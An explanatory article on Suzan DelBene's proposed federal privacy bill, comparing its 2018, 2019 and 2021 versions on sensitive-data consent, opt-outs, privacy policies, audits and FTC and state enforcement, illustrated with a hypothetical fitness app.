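# Suzan DelBene's Information Transparency and Personal Data Control Act

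## What the bill is and how often it was introduced

The Information Transparency and Personal Data Control Act is a proposed United States law on consumer privacy. Representative Suzan DelBene, a Democrat from Washington State, introduced it in the House of Representatives in September 2018, April 2019 and March 2021. It would have required companies to get people's express consent for certain uses of sensitive personal information, meaning listed categories such as health, precise location and web browsing history. For other personal data, companies would have had to let people object. They would also have had to publish a readable privacy policy and, unless exempt, pay for independent privacy audits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, would have written the detailed rules and enforced them, and state attorneys general could have acted where the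 FTC did not. No version of the bill got further than referral to a committee.

### The gap in federal law

The United States has no general law on what companies may do with personal data, and Congress has legislated one sector at a time. A clause in the last version of the bill, *H.R. 1816* (2021), preserves four of these sector laws: the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, for banks and other financial firms; the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, for doctors, hospitals and health insurers; the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, for school records; and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, for credit files. The clause omits a fifth, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which governs websites and apps that collect data from children under 13. The omission looks like an oversight, because the bill classed all information about under-13s as sensitive and so would have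 overlapped with the children's law.

Most of these laws apply only to certain holders of data. Federal law protects a diagnosis in a hospital's files, but usually not the same diagnosis typed into a search engine. In June 2026 a House subcommittee was still reviewing the SECURE Data Act, a proposal for the first national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Panel to Hold Hearing on Major Data Privacy Bill* (2026).

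Outside the regulated sectors, the FTC relies mainly on the Federal Trade Commission Act's general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." A company deceives people when, for example, it breaks a promise in its own privacy policy. A practice is unfair when it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test generally requires a company to ask people before selling their browsing history. If a company openly reserves the right to share data widely and then does so, the FTC has a much harder case.

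Penalties are another weakness. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It must first put the company under an order, and can then seek a fine if the company breaks it. In a one-page summary of the 2019 bill, *The Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act*, Rep. Suzan DelBene's office wrote, slightly inaccurately, that companies could face fines only for a "second violation of an FTC enforced rule." The FTC can already seek fines for a first knowing violation of a specific rule, such as its children's privacy rule. But it lacked a general privacy rule to enforce, and the bill would have ordered it to write one.

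### The sponsor

DelBene worked in the technology industry before entering the House in November 2012. She spent 12 years at Microsoft, most recently as corporate vice president for mobile communications, according to her office's *Full Biography*. She also helped start an online pharmacy and ran Nimble Technology, a business software company. She introduced the 2021 bill while chairing the New Democrat Coalition, the caucus of centrist and broadly business-friendly House Democrats, which she led from January 2021 to January 2023.

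DelBene never sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the bill all three times. In 2015 and 2016 she sat on Agriculture and on Judiciary, where one of her subcommittees dealt with intellectual property and the internet, according to *Committees and Caucuses* (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene). By September 2018 she had moved to Ways and Means, the tax-writing committee, and she was still there when she introduced the 2019 bill. The *Official Alphabetical List of the House of Representatives of the United States*, by House Clerk Cheryl Johnson (2020), lists only one other seat for her in that Congress, on a select committee for modernizing the House and Senate. She was vice chair of Ways and Means in the 2021–22 Congress.

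Her only link to Energy and Commerce was temporary. GovInfo's *DelBene, Suzan K. (a Representative from Washington)*, an index to the Congressional Record, records that in November 2015 she was appointed to a select panel that Republicans had set up under that committee to investigate Planned Parenthood. She therefore depended on other members to take up her privacy bill, and had no committee vote to offer in return.

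### One draft and three bills

The earliest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Online Transparency & Personal Data Control Act* (2018), is a discussion draft dated June 13, 2018. Members circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The draft was much broader than any version DelBene later introduced. It counted even a name or an email address as sensitive, so nearly every commercial website would have needed opt-in consent, meaning a user's express agreement beforehand.

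By September DelBene had narrowed that list, changed "Online" to "Information" in the title and added a power for state attorneys general to sue. Her office announced the bill on September 20, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov. The office's copy, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act* (2018), has a time stamp from that morning. She formally introduced the bill on September 24. The Congressional Record (2018) for that day lists it as H.R. 6864, with Hakeem Jeffries, a New York Democrat, as its only original cosponsor. BillSponsor's *House Bill 6864* (2018) lists no action after the bill's referral to committee the same day.

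DelBene reintroduced the bill in the next Congress as H.R. 2013. The new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act* (2019), added money and staff for the FTC and a section overriding state privacy laws. This version had the most cosponsors of the three, with 34, all Democrats, listed in LegiScan's *Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act* (2019).

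LegiScan's *Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act* (2021) lists 18 original cosponsors for the 2021 bill, H.R. 1816, and 11 who joined later, all of them again Democrats. Seventeen of the first 18 had also backed the 2019 bill, H.R. 2013. The other, Marilyn Strickland of Washington, had only joined the House that January. Sixteen of the 2019 cosponsors, including Jeffries, did not sign the new bill, though several had since left Congress. DelBene thus kept a core of supporters but added few new ones.

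| Bill | Introduced | Cosponsors | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6864 | September 24, 2018 | 1 Democrat at introduction, no Republicans | September 24, 2018: referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 2013 | April 1, 2019 | 34 Democrats, no Republicans | April 2, 2019: referral to the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce |
| H.R. 1816 | March 11, 2021 | 29 Democrats, no Republicans | March 12, 2021: referral to the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce |

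A bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress, as all three of DelBene's bills did. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce it under a new number.

The bill dates from 2018, although many accounts say 2019. The Congressional Record has an entry for it on September 24, 2018. DelBene's office copy of the 2019 text also has the reference "115H6864" in the top corner of its first page, which stands for the 2018 bill, House bill 6864 of the 115th Congress. Incomplete databases may have contributed to the mistake. ProPublica's *H.R.1816* (2021), for instance, links the 2021 bill to only one similar bill in other Congresses, although there had been two.

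The bill does not appear to have been introduced a fourth time. In 2023 the International Association of Privacy Professionals listed March 2021 as the most recent introduction, and its September 2025 tracker of federal privacy bills does not include DelBene's.

In 2019 DelBene added a "sense of Congress" section to the opening of the bill. It called for an American framework that "establishes global standards," which the 2021 version changed to one that "complements" them. The 2021 section also declared that individuals have rights to control their personal data, to see and correct it, and to expect reasonable limits on how much of it companies keep. A sense of Congress is a statement of opinion, so those rights would have been enforceable only if a later section repeated them as requirements.

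### From statute to binding rules

The bill would have set requirements for consent, privacy policies and audits, and the FTC would have turned them into binding regulations. For example, the bill required privacy policies to be concise and intelligible, and the FTC would have decided what a company must do to meet that standard. Every version of the bill directs the FTC to use the ordinary federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. When the FTC makes consumer-protection rules under its own statute, it normally has to follow a slower procedure with extra steps, including a chance for interested parties to be heard in person. Once the privacy rules were final, breaking one would have counted as breaking an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices.

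The FTC's deadline for issuing these rules grew sixfold between the June 2018 draft and H.R. 1816. The draft gave the FTC 90 days from enactment, which was unrealistic because the public comment period alone can take 60. The act would have taken effect 180 days after enactment, so the rules would also have been due three months before the act was in force. DelBene extended the deadline to one year in the bill of September 2018, as the trade outlet MeriTalk reported, and kept it at one year in 2019. In H.R. 1816 it became 18 months. The act would still have taken effect after 180 days, so it could have been in force for about a year before companies had detailed rules to follow.

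In her own one-page summary, DelBene nevertheless promised rules "no more than 90 days after enactment." The page is undated, but it mentions 50 new FTC employees, a provision that first appears in the 2019 bill. It also describes audits every two years, as in the June 2018 draft, although the 2019 text called for annual ones. Her staff most likely reused an old summary and updated only parts of it.

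### Who the rules would have covered

Both 2018 texts placed the duties on an "operator," meaning anyone who runs a commercial website or online service and collects personal information through it. In September DelBene added data brokers, companies that buy and sell consumer data without dealing with consumers directly. Despite the bill's new title, the definition still centered on websites and online services, so a shop that collected customer data only at the till would probably not have been covered.

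The 2019 bill replaced the term "operator" with "controller" and "processor", two terms familiar from European privacy law. A controller is a person or company that, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means of processing" sensitive personal information. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Neither definition mentions the internet. If a supermarket chain decides to record what its loyalty-card members buy, the chain is the controller, and the cloud company that stores the records for it is a processor.

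A third party is an outside recipient that does more than serve the controller, such as an advertising firm that gets a supermarket's records for its own use. The definition has always had exceptions, such as for companies that use the data only to detect fraud or comply with the law. The exception for service providers changed between versions. The 2019 bill excluded a provider from the definition if its contract barred it from using the information for its own benefit. The 2021 bill instead based the exception on the limits of the user's consent.

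DelBene also narrowed the definition of a processor in H.R. 1816. A company would have remained a processor only while it followed the controller's documented instructions, and would have become a controller once it used the data for its own purposes. A cloud company that mined the supermarket's records for its own ends, for example, would have become a controller. The bill also placed some duties directly on processors and third parties, whereas the 2019 text had placed requirements only on controllers.

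The bill's text did not always apply these distinctions consistently. The definition of a controller mentions only sensitive personal information, yet controllers also had to let people opt out of the use of non-sensitive data. Read literally, a company with no sensitive data would not be a controller and would not have to offer an opt-out. This can hardly have been intended, because the bill separately exempts controllers without sensitive data from audits, and that exemption would be pointless if no such controllers existed. The 2021 text has a more serious error in its main sentence, which is ungrammatical. The 2019 version covered any controller "that provides services to the public involving" the collection or use of sensitive data. The 2021 version would have required controllers, processors and third parties "to make available to the public involving the collection" of such data. Committees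 routinely fix such errors when they take up a bill, but the subcommittee never took up this one.

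## Which data needed consent and what companies had to tell users

The bill required opt-in consent only for sensitive personal information and let users opt out for other data. DelBene changed the list of what counted as sensitive in every version.

### What counted as sensitive

The final list, in H.R. 1816, has 16 entries:

- **Identity and money:** Social Security numbers, other unique government-issued identifiers, financial account numbers, and login details for financial accounts
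- **Health and the body:** health information, mental or physical diagnoses, genetic data, and biometric information such as fingerprints
- **Belief and status:** religious beliefs; sexual orientation, gender identity or intersex status; and citizenship or immigration status
- **Behavior and communications:** precise location, web browsing and app usage history, the content of personal messages and calls, and records of personal phone calls
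- **Children:** any information about a child under 13

The June 2018 draft named 22 types of data, and the bill of September 2018 named 15. The main changes were these:

| Data | June 2018 | September 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers | Yes | No | No | No |
| IP addresses, device identifiers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Children's data | Under 18 | Under 13 | Under 13 | Under 13 |
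| Location | Any | Precise | Precise | Precise |
| Political preferences, relationships | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic data | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Passwords | Any account | Any account | Any account | Financial accounts |
| Gender identity, immigration status | No | No | No | Yes |

The cuts of September 2018 made an opt-in system workable. A website receives a visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, before it can display anything, including a request for consent. The June draft exempted technically necessary operations only for security or for a service the user had already consented to. But the cuts also weakened protection for device identifiers, which advertisers use to follow people from app to app, by moving these identifiers to the opt-out class.

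The 2019 version dropped political preferences from the list of data that needed consent, so a data broker could have compiled people's political views until they objected. No version listed race or ethnicity. The new age limit for children matched the one in the existing federal children's privacy law, which requires a parent's consent, but DelBene's texts did not specify who would consent for a child.

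The 2018 and 2019 versions defined sensitive data as information about an identifiable person "including the following," so the listed items were only examples. Taken literally, this made all personal data sensitive and left nothing in the opt-out class. The two 2018 texts also let the FTC add categories. The 2021 bill dropped "including," which limited sensitive data to the listed items. The Library of Congress summary on ProPublica's page for the 2021 bill still describes identifiable information as "generally" sensitive, which fits the 2019 wording better.

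### De-identified, public and employment data

The 2019 text was the first to exclude de-identified information, publicly available information and "information related to employment" from the sensitive class. DelBene never defined "publicly available," so it is unclear whether a religious belief mentioned in a public social media post would have lost its protection. The 2021 text defined data as de-identified if it could not reasonably be linked to a person or device, the company publicly promised not to re-identify it, and a contract or other legal obligation bound anyone who received it.

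The employment exclusion was the broadest. The 2021 version of the bill expanded it to cover job applicants, employees, contractors, interns, volunteers and visitors, along with business contact details and emergency contacts. Under the bill, a warehouse could have scanned its workers' fingerprints or tracked their movements without asking for their consent.

The HR Policy Association, which represents the heads of human resources at 400 of the largest employers, had lobbied for the exclusion. In *Moderate House Democrats Rally Around Data Privacy*, it called the 2019 version "a significant positive for employers." Two years later, in *Democratic House Privacy Bill Excludes Employment*, it described the broader version as "a welcome feature." The association argued in a letter about privacy legislation that covering employment data could undermine employers' efforts on pay, benefits and workplace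 safety. That argument is reasonable for payroll and benefits records but weaker for the tracking of workers, which the clause also exempted.

DelBene "purposely wanted to focus just on the consumer data privacy side" so that the bill could pass, according to Bloomberg Government's *Democrat Renews Data Privacy Effort With First Bill of 2021* (2021). California's original privacy law had a similar exclusion for employee data, but the stronger law due to take effect in January 2023 would cover employees, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Comparison of the CCPA & CPRA with Pending 2021 Comprehensive Federal Privacy* (2021).

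### When companies had to ask

The September 2018 and 2019 versions of the bill required companies, unless an exemption applied, to get users' "affirmative, express, and opt-in consent" before collecting, storing, processing, selling, sharing or otherwise using their sensitive personal information. The Congressional Research Service, which writes official summaries of bills, described the 2019 rule as requiring consent "to collect or use" sensitive data.

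The 2021 bill, H.R. 1816, had a narrower consent rule that was much harder to follow. It required consent for any function involving "the sale, sharing, or other disclosure" of sensitive data, "including sharing sensitive personal information with third parties, if" the third party would use the data "for purposes other than the purposes outlined in the notice." The consent requirement no longer listed collection, storage or a company's own use.

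The "if" is ambiguous. On a narrow reading, it applies to the whole sentence, so a company needs consent only when an outside recipient will use the data for a purpose that the notice does not state. MLex's *US congressional moderate hopes her privacy proposal heads off state laws* (2021) and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner both read it roughly this way. On a broad reading, it applies only to the example about third parties, so every sale or disclosure needs consent.

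The narrow reading, which requires consent only for purposes outside the notice, fits the words better, because the condition would add nothing if every disclosure already needed consent. But this reading makes the rule nearly circular. A company requests consent through its privacy policy, and once the policy describes a purpose, that purpose is in the notice and no longer needs consent. The rule would then matter mainly when a company finds a new purpose for data it already holds. Another clause barred third parties from going beyond "the limits of the consent granted," but it would have little effect where no consent was required.

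The copy of the 2021 bill on DelBene's website applies the consent rule to "the collection, sale, sharing, or other disclosure" of sensitive data, but the official text omits the word "collection." The official file is labeled "first star print," the term for a corrected reissue, so someone may have cut the word deliberately.

Press and legal summaries differ accordingly on which acts needed consent. The privacy professionals' association IAPP included collection in *The first but not the last comprehensive U.S. federal privacy bill* (2021). The law firm alert Hinshaw's *Privacy Bill Essentials* (2021) added "using," and Next TV's *New Federal Data Privacy Bill Introduced* reported that consent would cover any collection, storage or sharing. These accounts fit the 2019 bill, and IAPP's also fits the website copy, but none matches the official 2021 text.

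### The opt-out for other data

The June 2018 draft had no opt-out. DelBene added one in September, when she moved names, email addresses and similar data out of the sensitive class. From then on, the bill let users object "at any time" to the collection, storage, sale, sharing or other use of non-sensitive personal information.

DelBene's 2021 bill made the right to opt out more practical by requiring controllers to pass a user's objection on to the processors and third parties that had received the data. Those recipients had to comply, and the controller was not liable if they didn't. The opt-out was broader than California's, which covered the sale or sharing of data but not its collection or storage.

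The bill never defined non-sensitive personal information, so the scope of that category was vague. The employment exclusion removed workers' data from the sensitive category, but not from the bill as a whole. Read literally, the bill might have let employees object to the use of their own personnel files. The HR Policy Association evidently read it differently, since it reported that the bill "would not cover employment data."

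### Uses that needed no consent

One of the bill's two kinds of exemption, for "necessary operations and security purposes," lifted all the main requirements, including the privacy policy and the opt-out, for uses such as detecting fraud, answering a court order, fixing technical errors and doing research in the public interest. In the 2019 version this exemption covered only sensitive data, so a fraudster could have opted out of a bank's use of non-sensitive data to catch fraud. DelBene corrected this mistake in 2021.

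The 2021 bill also extended this exemption to completing transactions, product recalls and credit reporting. The loosely worded credit clause exempts uses authorized by the Fair Credit Reporting Act "or used by a commercial credit ..." which could cover everything a credit bureau does with personal data, including selling marketing lists.

The other exemption, "reasonable expectation of users," lifted only the opt-in requirement. It applied when a use of data was consistent with the company's relationship with its users, as a reasonable user would understand it. For example, a map app would not need to ask before using a person's location to give directions.

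In 2019 this exemption covered processing, storage and collection, but not sale or sharing. In 2021 DelBene added selling and sharing, and gave a list of examples:

- carrying out a contract, including a loyalty program
- taking payments and delivering goods
- marketing to users, as long as they could opt out
- extending a business relationship or inviting people to join a promotion, again with an opt-out
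- internal research to improve, repair or develop products

The list ends with "municipal governments," which is not a purpose at all. The marketing item has a typing error, "marking goods or services."

These examples fit poorly with the official wording of the consent rule. If companies never needed consent for their own use of data, internal research needed no exemption. The drafters probably wrote the exemptions for a rule that covered collection, as the website copy does.

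### A fitness app under the 2019 and 2021 texts

A hypothetical fitness app with 300,000 users records their precise location during runs. Both texts treat location as sensitive, and the company is the controller. It wants to use the data for internal research, its own marketing and two sales to outside companies. Its privacy policy states the purpose of only one of the sales.

| Use of location data | 2019 text | 2021 text, narrow reading | 2021 text, broad reading |
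|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Opt-in, unless a reasonable user would expect it | No consent | No consent |
| Own marketing | Opt-in, unless a reasonable user would expect it | No consent; opt-out arguably required | No consent; opt-out arguably required |
| Sale for a stated purpose | Opt-in | No consent | Opt-in |
| Sale for an unstated purpose | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in |

Under the 2019 text, a runner would expect the company behind a running app to use their routes to correct its distance counter, so that research would need no consent. Using the same routes to design an insurance product would probably need it. A runner might also expect ads for a paid version of the app, but ads based on which shops they pass would be harder to justify. The FTC would have had to decide in its rules which uses were exempt. Selling the routes would have needed consent, since the exemption did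 not cover sales.

The 2021 version of the bill made internal research plainly exempt from the consent requirement, along with marketing if users could opt out. It is unclear whether the opt-out condition covered a company's own marketing, because the official text required consent only for disclosures. A company could argue that its own marketing never needed the exemption, so it did not have to offer an opt-out.

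On the narrow reading, the company could sell a runner's routes for a stated purpose without consent. The runner could not opt out either, because the general opt-out right covers only non-sensitive data. Runners could therefore stop the company from selling their email addresses but not their routes, even though the bill was meant to give sensitive data the strongest protection. If the company sold the routes for an unstated purpose, it would need consent on either reading, and it would also have broken the separate duty to state its purposes in the policy.

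DelBene's own description of the 2021 bill differs from both readings. The Benton Institute's *Rep DelBene Introduces National Consumer Data Privacy Legislation* summarizes the bill as letting users opt in before companies used their most sensitive data "in ways they might not expect." This describes the reasonable-expectation test fairly well, but the official consent rule did not cover a company's own unexpected uses. On the narrow reading, a sentence in the policy could also authorize a sale that no runner would expect.

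When DelBene introduced the bill, reporters asked her whether companies would simply write very broad policies to avoid asking for consent. According to MLex, she replied, "There may be new services that come up," and "We want to make sure there's opt-in there." Her answer suggests that she too saw the opt-in mainly as a check on new purposes. She added that the FTC might clarify how notice and consent should work. The agency could have required companies to state their purposes specifically, but it could not have rewritten the statute.

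### What the privacy policy had to contain

Every version required a policy that was concise, intelligible, in plain language, easy to notice and free of charge, with visual aids where they helped. The 2021 bill extended the duty from controllers to processors and third parties. Their policies had to state:

- who was collecting or processing the data, and how to contact them
- the purpose of collecting, using, selling or sharing it
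- which categories of sensitive data they collected and shared
- which categories of third parties would receive it, and for what general purposes
- how to withdraw consent
- how to view or obtain the data, and whether users could export it to another service
- how the company protected the data from unauthorized access

Under the 2019 text, companies also had to state how long they and any third party would keep the data, whether they would use it to build profiles of users, and whether they would combine those profiles across platforms. DelBene dropped these requirements in 2021. The 2019 text required the policy to identify the "third parties" who would receive the data, which most naturally means naming them. The 2021 text required only "categories of third parties," so the fitness app could have written "advertising partners." Yet according to the 2021 bill's summary, companies would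 disclose "with whom" they shared personal information.

These cuts matter more if the consent rule is read narrowly, so that disclosing a purpose removed the need to ask for consent. The privacy policy would then often be a user's only protection, and the cuts made it less informative. The June 2018 draft included a requirement that would have helped. Companies would have had to explain which data each function needed and what would happen if a user refused to provide it.

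### Access and correction

Bloomberg Government reported that the 2021 bill would let consumers access and correct their data. Those rights appear only in the nonbinding sense of Congress that opens the bill. The binding provisions come closest to a right of access by requiring companies to explain in their privacy policies how users can view or obtain their data.

That duty arguably implies that every company offers some means of access, but it sets no deadline and does not expressly require a company to answer a request. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner thought it unclear whether access was a right at all, and IAPP listed access, correction and deletion as "notably missing." IAPP's account is closer to the text. No binding clause mentions correction, and deletion does not appear even in the opening section. The *Control Our Data Act*, a Republican draft from the same year (2021), had a section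 on rights to access, correct and delete personal information, so support for these rights extended beyond the Democratic left.

### Consent and data minimization

The main objection to privacy laws based on consent is that people agree without reading. DelBene herself wrote in *280 million Americans have no control over their data* that "we've all" met a confusing pop-up in a new app and clicked "I Agree" without thinking. This is anecdotal, but it is a notable admission from the sponsor of a consent bill. She also cited a figure that 46 percent of Americans feel they have lost control of their data, evidently despite years of privacy notices and "agree" buttons.

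The bill may also have left people little choice, because it let a company refuse service to anyone who withheld consent. DelBene defended this with the example of an app that cannot find a nearby restaurant without the user's location. That example justifies refusing service when the service needs the data, but it does not justify a fitness app turning away runners who refuse to have their routes sold. The *Privacy Bill of Rights Act*, a 2019 Senate bill, included a section prohibiting "take-it-or-leave-it" terms, and DelBene's bill had no equivalent.

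One argument for requiring consent is that people differ in what they are willing to share, and consent lets each of them decide. An opt-in model would let consumers "pick and choose who has access to their information," as DelBene put it in her summary of the 2019 bill. It would also protect people who do nothing, whose data companies could use under an opt-out model. The bill's exemptions would have meant that companies didn't have to ask about routine uses, so users might have paid more attention to the remaining requests. But both the 2019 and 2021 texts allowed a company to put its request in the privacy policy, where few people would look.

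Data minimization limits what companies may collect, keep or share to what a legitimate purpose requires, regardless of what users agree to. Under such a limit, a fitness app could record a runner's location during a run but not overnight, even if the runner had clicked "I Agree." The *Control Our Data Act* had a section requiring a legitimate purpose for collecting, using or sharing personal information, and the main federal privacy proposals of 2022 and 2024 relied heavily on minimization. DelBene endorsed the idea in the 2021 bill's sense of Congress section but put no such limit in the binding sections.

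Minimization is also difficult, because regulators or courts must decide what a service needs. They could block uses that some people would gladly accept, such as sharing running routes with a medical study. A law can combine minimization and consent by setting an outer limit on collection and requiring consent within it. Such a limit in H.R. 1816 would have made the "if" in its consent rule much less important, since an app does not need to sell a runner's route to record it.

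## Audits, enforcement and the right to sue

The bill relied on private auditors to check how companies handled sensitive data. It relied on the FTC and state attorneys general to sue companies that broke the rules, and no version let users sue.

### What the auditor had to certify

The bill required companies that used sensitive data, unless exempt, to hire an independent outside auditor. The auditor had to list the company's privacy and security controls, such as limits on which employees could open customer files, and judge whether they suited the company's size and the kind of data it held. The auditor also had to certify whether the controls had worked well enough throughout the audit period to give "reasonable assurance" of protection.

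From 2019, versions of DelBene's bill would have required the company to publish whether the audit found it "compliant," but they never specified what it had to comply with. An auditor who checked only the required items could approve a fitness app's encryption and staff training without checking whether runners had agreed to the sale of their routes.

DelBene repeatedly changed who needed an audit, how often, and who would see it:

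| | June 2018 | September 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every two years | Yearly | Yearly | Every two years |
| Size exemption | None | 500 or fewer employees | Data on 5,000 or fewer people | Data on 250,000 or fewer people a year |
| When the FTC got the audit | Always | After alleging a violation | After alleging a violation | Always |
| When a state got it | No provision | After alleging a violation | After alleging a violation | On written request, after alleging a violation |
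| What the public got | Redacted audit | Nothing | Whether the company was compliant | Whether the company was compliant |

The employee test in the September 2018 text was a poor measure of risk, since a data broker with 40 employees can hold records on millions of people. Later versions fixed this by counting the people whose data a company held. The 2019 threshold of 5,000 people would have required audits of many local clinics, while the 2021 threshold would have exempted a company holding health records for a mid-sized city. The 2021 exemption also named only controllers. Read literally, it would have exempted a clinic with 10,000 patients from audits but not the small firm that processed its records.

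Earlier versions of the bill gave the auditor 60 days after the end of the period under review, but the 2021 version required the audit to be completed within 60 days of "a substantial change" to the privacy policy. That could mean an extra audit after every major rewrite, which would give companies a reason not to update outdated policies.

### How well outside privacy audits have worked

The FTC has long required similar audits through consent orders, settlements in which a company accepts binding obligations without a trial. Google came under one in 2011 and Facebook in 2012. DelBene's drafters evidently borrowed from these orders, since the bill's audit clause and the certificate that Google's auditor signed both contain the phrase "with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance."

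The early audits were weak. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, found that Google's auditor had checked only seven general points, such as whether the company had a written privacy program and employees working on it. The auditors also relied on "management assertions," the company's own statements about its program. Gray, who once worked at the FTC, quotes a security expert who compared this kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. The seven points were visible, but heavy redactions kept Gray from confirming which auditing standards applied.

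Facebook's auditor, PwC, concluded in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively, according to a redacted report that the privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained. By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data on 87 million users, and Facebook had known about it since December 2015.

Stricter terms seem to help. In 2020 a court approved a $5 billion settlement with Facebook over breaches of its first FTC order, and the new order gave the outside assessor a larger role. The next assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, reported "gaps and weaknesses" in July 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The FTC relied on those findings in 2023 when it proposed to stop the company, by then called Meta, from making money from children's data. Meta called the proposal baseless and described its privacy program as industry-leading. Outsiders could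 not judge who was right because the FTC had blacked out so much of its public filing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini could not tell what the gaps were (*Round Three*, 2023).

The FTC also tightened its data security orders. Assessors must now give the agency documents that support their conclusions, and the FTC can approve or reject assessors every two years, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Announces Improvements to FTC Orders in Data Security Cases* (2020).

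H.R. 1816 moved partway toward this model. The FTC would have received every audit and written rules on auditors' qualifications and duties, and it could have used those rules to require independent testing. But the company would still have chosen and paid its auditor. The bill mentioned only one conflict of interest, that of an auditor who invents violations to sell the remedy. The Google and Facebook audits suggest that an auditor is more likely to accept a paying client's claims too readily.

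### Penalties and the FTC's reach

The bill treated a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, so the FTC could have sought civil penalties (fines paid to the government) for a first offense. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* explains that these penalties apply only if the company acted knowingly or if the violation should have been obvious in the circumstances.

The current maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). If a fitness app unlawfully sold the routes of 300,000 runners, and a court counted each runner as one violation, the maximum would be about $15.9 billion. No court would award that much, because judges must consider a company's culpability and ability to pay. In 2019 the video app Musical.ly, by then TikTok, paid $5.7 million over children's data. That was less than 1 percent of its parent company's annual revenue,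 according to CircleID's *US FTC Says It Lacks Resources to Enforce Privacy Violations* (2019).

The 2021 bill applied the FTC Act's penalties to anyone who broke the new law, although the law firm Hinshaw described it as silent on penalties. The 2019 text treated a breach as "a violation of a rule under" a section of the FTC Act, but the 2021 text mistakenly dropped the words "of a rule under." That section only gives the FTC power to write rules, so a company cannot violate it. A defendant might have argued on this ground that it could not be fined, but the separate penalty clause was a good counterargument.

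The FTC cannot impose these fines itself. It normally refers a penalty case to the Department of Justice, and can file the case only if the department declines or fails to act within 45 days. For rule violations, the FTC can also ask a court for refunds or damages on consumers' behalf. That power became more important in April 2021, a month after DelBene introduced H.R. 1816, when the Supreme Court ended the agency's main alternative way of getting refunds for consumers.

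H.R. 1816 then weakened these powers with a cure period. The FTC would have had to notify a controller of an alleged violation and allow 30 days to correct it, unless the violation was wilful. This would largely have restored the unpenalized first offense for careless companies, which DelBene had criticized in her one-page summary. The bill also did not define "cure", even though a company that can rewrite its privacy policy in 30 days cannot retrieve location data that a buyer has already copied.

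The bill would have extended the FTC's authority over telephone and internet carriers. The FTC Act largely excludes "common carriers," a category that covers telephone service and has at times covered internet access, depending on the Federal Communications Commission's rules. The June 2018 draft kept that exclusion, but every later version removed it for the purposes of the bill. The 2021 version also made the FTC the only federal agency that could take enforcement action over carriers' privacy practices.

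### Staff and money

In April 2019 the FTC had 40 employees for privacy and data security, according to a letter from its chairman to House leaders (The Hill, *FTC says it only has 40 employees overseeing privacy and data security*). Britain's regulator had about 500, although its duties were somewhat different. Only five people at the FTC were technologists, according to a hearing transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019).

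The 2019 bill required the FTC to hire 50 more people, 15 of them with technology expertise, and authorized $35 million. This was a modest sum given that, less than two weeks earlier, Energy and Commerce leaders had asked the FTC what it would do with an extra $50 million, $75 million or $100 million, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *E&C Leaders Want to Know How FTC Could Boost Privacy* (2019). In 2021 DelBene raised the figures to 500 people and $350 million, but required only 50 of the new hires to have technology expertise.

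The FTC's privacy staff is still small. The agency's 2027 budget request includes 71 employees and $17.8 million for privacy and identity protection, almost unchanged from 2026, according to MLex (2026). The agency's total budget this year is $383.7 million. At about $250,000 per employee, the rate in the request, 500 new employees would cost $125 million a year, and the $350 million in DelBene's bill would last just under three years. The bill did not specify how long the money was meant to last.

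H.R. 1816 authorized funding for the FTC but did not guarantee it. An authorization permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, but the agency receives money only through a separate appropriations act, which can provide less or nothing. The bill could therefore have left the FTC with a legal duty to hire 500 people and no means of paying them. Congress could also have expanded the staff without passing a privacy bill. The *Letter to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recommended more money through appropriations as the simplest and quickest way to improve the FTC's work.

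### A state case against the fitness app

Suppose the fitness app sells its runners' locations for a purpose missing from its privacy policy, so that it needed consent on any reading of the 2021 text. With 300,000 users, it is too large for the audit exemption. A state attorney general learns of the sale before the FTC does. Under H.R. 1816, the case would go like this:

1. The attorney general puts the allegation to the company and requests its audit in writing. The company has 10 days to hand it over.
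2. The attorney general notifies the FTC, which starts a 60-day period in which the state cannot sue.
3. The attorney general gives the company 30 days to cure the violation, unless it was wilful. The bill does not prevent these 30 days from running during the FTC's 60.
4. If the FTC has not sued by day 60 and the company has not cured the violation, the attorney general sends the FTC a copy of the complaint and sues in federal court. The FTC may join the case and appeal the result.
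5. If the state wins, the court can issue an injunction, an order to stop the unlawful sales. It cannot award damages to the runners or fine the company under this section.

An app that stopped selling routes on day 29 could argue that it had cured the violation, and it would keep the money from the earlier sales. If its managers knew that they needed consent, the violation would be wilful and the company would have no right to a cure period. But the attorney general might have to prove that they knew, and the audit would probably help little.

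The FTC's 60 days might also have been too short for a penalty case. If the violation was not wilful, the FTC would have had to wait 30 days for a cure, and the Justice Department would then have had up to 45 days to take the case, a total of up to 75. States might therefore often have sued first. The FTC could still have sought penalties later, because the bill barred only state suits that duplicated a pending federal one.

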